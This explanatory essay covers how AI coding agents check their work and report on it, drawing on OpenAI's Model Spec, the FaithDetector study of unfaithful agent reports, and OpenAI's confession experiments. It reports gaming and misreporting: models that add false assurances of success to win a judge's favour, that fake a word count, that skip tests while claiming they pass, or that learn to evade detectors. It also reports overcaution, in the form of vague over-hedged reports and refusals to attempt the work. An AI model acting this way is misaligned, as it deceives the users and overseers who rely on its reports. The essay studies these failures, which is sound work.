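Hedging reduces the harm of a wrong answer, but it also makes a right answer less useful. Checking can work better than hedging because it can show that a right answer deserves confidence or that a wrong one needs replacing. The document therefore instructs models to use reasoning and tools to raise their confidence "when appropriate", but lets them decide when that is.

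In one of OpenAI's worked examples, the model should search the web when asked for the population of Paraguay, and an out-of-date figure from memory counts as a violation. In another, about a hard mathematics problem, a confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is giving up with "This question is too hard for me." OpenAI marks a flawed solution as having "minor issues" if the model admits that it relied on an assumption it isn't sure of, so the admission reduces the fault but doesn't remove it.

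Yet disclosure is sometimes enough. If a user asks for a poem in which every line has 9 or 13 syllables, the model may deliver one with a note that the user might want to double-check the count. A wrong syllable does little harm, and the user can count as well as the model can. An agent with a test suite that runs in one minute is closer to the Paraguay example, where the tool for checking is readily available.

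The rules also differ in how easily a user or developer can override them. OpenAI makes its advice on expressing uncertainty a "guideline", which a user can override implicitly. Overriding the rules against lying and factual errors takes an explicit instruction. No user or developer can override the rule on controlling side effects. Under that rule, the model should prefer reversible steps and consider making backups or trying a dry run before an irreversible one. So a model that follows the document must always be careful about deleting the shop's accounts, but may leave out a flag if the user seems not to want one.

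A model may omit flags entirely when a program will read its output. In one example, a developer asks the model to add type labels to some code that contains a likely bug, and to output only the code. OpenAI says the model should leave the bug alone and not mention it, but should point it out if a user makes much the same request in a chat. Omitting the warning keeps the output usable by software that expects only code, but the next agent in a chain gets no warning unless the developer has provided a separate place for one.

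OpenAI revised its Model Spec again in December 2025, when it announced new principles for teenage users in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as filling in details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. This is close to the conditional rule, which gives agents wide discretion over ordinary work and much less over anything that could do lasting damage.

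Models do not always follow written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own. All the conversations were text only and most were simple, and Guo and Wolfe kept their tests of agents internal. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent runs a test suite when it should.

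Anthropic and OpenAI demand more in their advice to programmers than in their general rules. Anthropic's *Best practices* tells programmers to have Claude show evidence, such as test output, instead of asserting that the work succeeded. It also suggests having a fresh model try to refute the result, so that the agent doesn't grade its own work. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends that the standing instructions for its Codex agent explain what "done" means and how to verify work. Most of this advice depends on the programmer setting it up, so a shop owner who types "fix the search" gets whatever the agent does by default.

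### What a log can prove

A status claim is fairly easy to verify. If an agent writes "I ran the tests after my last edit", a reader can look for that run in the log. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to make such comparisons automatically. It uses the model GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report, compare each with the log, and label it faithful or unfaithful, citing the evidence. Its instructions draw on the kinds of error the researchers had already found in real reports.

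FaithDetector scored 93.06% on a measure called macro-F1, across 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The same underlying model scored 80.42% when it was given the same reports and logs and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

That 93.06% is neither the share of false claims caught nor the share of claims judged correctly. It starts from two other figures. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that were right, which was 90.93%. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that it caught, which was 86.98%. The F1 score combines them:

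F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This calculation gives 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. These scores imply that the sample contained about 480 unfaithful claims and 1,870 faithful ones. By the same estimate, FaithDetector caught about 420 of the unfaithful claims, missed about 60, and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful ones.

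The detector would be less useful if agents became more honest. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful and its error rates stayed the same, more than half of its alarms would be false, and users might learn to ignore them as they do other warnings.

In one case, FaithDetector caught an agent that claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", meaning that more entries load as the user scrolls down, when the code had a "Load more" button instead. The simple request did not catch this. FaithDetector also raised a false alarm over a claim about the file created by an installation command. The researchers had accepted that claim without a later check. A developer who penalized agents for every such alarm would accidentally make checking compulsory where it is of little use.

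The log of the monitored release shows which errors the agent searched for, but a reviewer has to judge whether that search was adequate. That depends on what else might have gone wrong, how long a wider search would have taken and what the user was relying on, and sensible reviewers could disagree. FaithDetector does not flag an agent that runs no checks and says so.

This difference in enforcement is an argument for the disclosure rule, since developers can train and test agents against a standard only if they can tell when an agent breaks it. The argument is weaker when someone has specified the check in advance. For example, developers can use a log to confirm that an agent followed the instruction "Run the test suite after your last edit" as easily as they can confirm any claim in a report.

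### What training rewards

During training, a model attempts a task many times and receives higher rewards for better attempts, so it learns to do whatever scores well. If confident claims of success raise its score, it learns to make them. Yang and colleagues cite a case from a project called Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model had to predict what software tools would output. The model learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and another model acting as judge gave it higher scores even though the predictions were no more accurate.

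Punishing false claims is the obvious correction, but on its own it teaches a different bad habit. Suppose the agent has fixed the search and run the 12 tests that concern empty queries, all of which passed. It has not run the other 188. It could report this in three ways:

| Report | Reward for claiming success | Penalty for false claims only | Reward for a faithful account |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fixed, and all 200 tests pass." | High | Low | Low |
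| "The 12 empty-query tests pass. I have not run the other 188." | Lower | High | High |
| "I changed the search, but I cannot say whether it works." | Low | High | Low |

If an agent is penalized only for false claims, a vague report serves it as well as an accurate one, and in practice may serve it better. FaithDetector wrongly flags about 2% of faithful claims, so if it were used to assign penalties, each true statement the agent added would carry a small risk of a penalty and bring no reward, and the agent would be safest making no definite claims.

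Yang and colleagues propose a test to expose this. Researchers would compare an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one, all describing the same work with the same log. The three should receive the same credit for the task but different scores for reporting. Yang and colleagues have not run the test, and it is unclear whether feedback based on it would make agents' reports more faithful without making their work worse.

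A developer could reward faithful detail by adding points for supported claims and subtracting points for unsupported ones. If a supported claim earned one point and an unsupported claim lost four, making a claim would raise the agent's expected score only when the agent was more than 80% sure of it. The agent might then pad its reports with safe trivia such as "I opened the search file." It would be better to give credit only for facts the reader needs, such as whether the fix works, which tests ran and which did not.

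Training directly against a detector also carries a risk. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect one, much as the Qwen-AgentWorld model learned to produce outputs its judge favored. An agent might learn, for example, that the detector never flags "should be in good shape now".

None of this makes an agent run more tests. The proposed test keeps the work fixed, so an agent that ran nothing and said so would get full marks for reporting. An agent would learn to test its code if its reward depended on whether the code worked. If its first attempt is wrong 20% of the time, and its tests catch 90% of the faults and it repairs all the faults they catch, testing raises its success rate from 80% to 98%. But developers need a reliable way to tell whether the work is correct, and there is no hidden test suite for much of what agents do, such as writing a market report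 or tidying a customer database.

### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes experiments that rewarded a version of GPT-5 Thinking for honesty in a separate message. The model first answered the user as usual. It was then told to write a "confession", in which it listed what the answer should have achieved, judged whether the answer had done so, and named any doubts or difficult decisions. A separate scoring model rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession could affect the reward for the original answer.

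Willison (2026) quotes the OpenAI researchers Barak, Wu, Chen and Joglekar, who compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. Unlike a person who turns himself in, a model that behaved badly keeps what it gained and earns a further reward for confessing, so it has no reason to hide anything.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its private reasoning that its counts might not be exact, then printed "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence, as though it had counted. In the confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement. Printing the number is a minor case of the same fault as an unchecked "All tests pass". The admission would have been more useful in the letter, where the user could see it.

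OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As worded, that is a share of all cases, including those with no violation, so the share of violations that the model failed to confess must be higher. If it had broken its instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

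In another experiment, the researchers used a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse as the model learned to fool the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, eventually admitting close to 100% of violations. The researchers think a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a convincing false one. This is encouraging for honest work reports, though OpenAI describes the work as a small proof of concept.

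Most failures to confess came from models that had misunderstood the instructions or had not realised they had made a mistake. An agent that never tried a query made of spaces cannot confess that such a query crashes the search. It could confess that it tested only one kind of query, if it recognised that as a shortcoming.

Confessions do not stop the bad behaviour either, as OpenAI acknowledges. An agent could skip the tests, keep the reward for a confident answer and earn a second reward for admitting it afterwards. Developers could use what they learn from confessions to improve the main training, for example by adding tasks in which skipping the tests leads to failure. They could not simply penalise the model for what it confessed, because that would discourage confession. The admission also goes to whoever asks for the confession, so the agent's user does not learn of it unless the developer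 passes it on.

### Deciding in advance what to check

The conditional rule is the best of the three, but it should leave the agent as little as possible to decide. Many of the judgements it requires can be made before the agent starts. For the search fix, the shop's programmer can write in the standing instructions that "done" means the whole suite has passed since the last edit, and install a hook that runs the suite. The agent then can't skip a one-minute test because it seems too much trouble. In the guide for organisations, Anthropic recommends attaching the test output to the proposed change, so that the person who approves it can concentrate on whether the change is what they wanted.

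The payment change still needs a flag, but the shop doesn't have to depend on someone noticing it in a report. The software can keep the new code off the live site until somebody supplies the password and the tests pass.

Before deleting any accounts, the agent should be required to list them, compare the list with the order records and show the result to a person. It might also propose a safer alternative. In a similar example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead. Archived accounts could be restored if the list turned out to be wrong.

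Such pauses have to be rare, because a person who has already approved 50 requests that morning does little to protect the shop's customers by approving another. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial steps may lead them to approve everything. Claude Code's users were approving 97% of requests before Anthropic stopped asking by default.

These arrangements suit a team with a programmer who has time to set them up. A shop owner working alone will probably never write standing instructions or install a hook, and so depends on the habits the developer has trained into the agent. The developer should therefore make the agent run any existing test suite that takes only a few minutes, unless the user says otherwise. If the agent doesn't run the tests, it should say so and give a reason that can be confirmed from the log.
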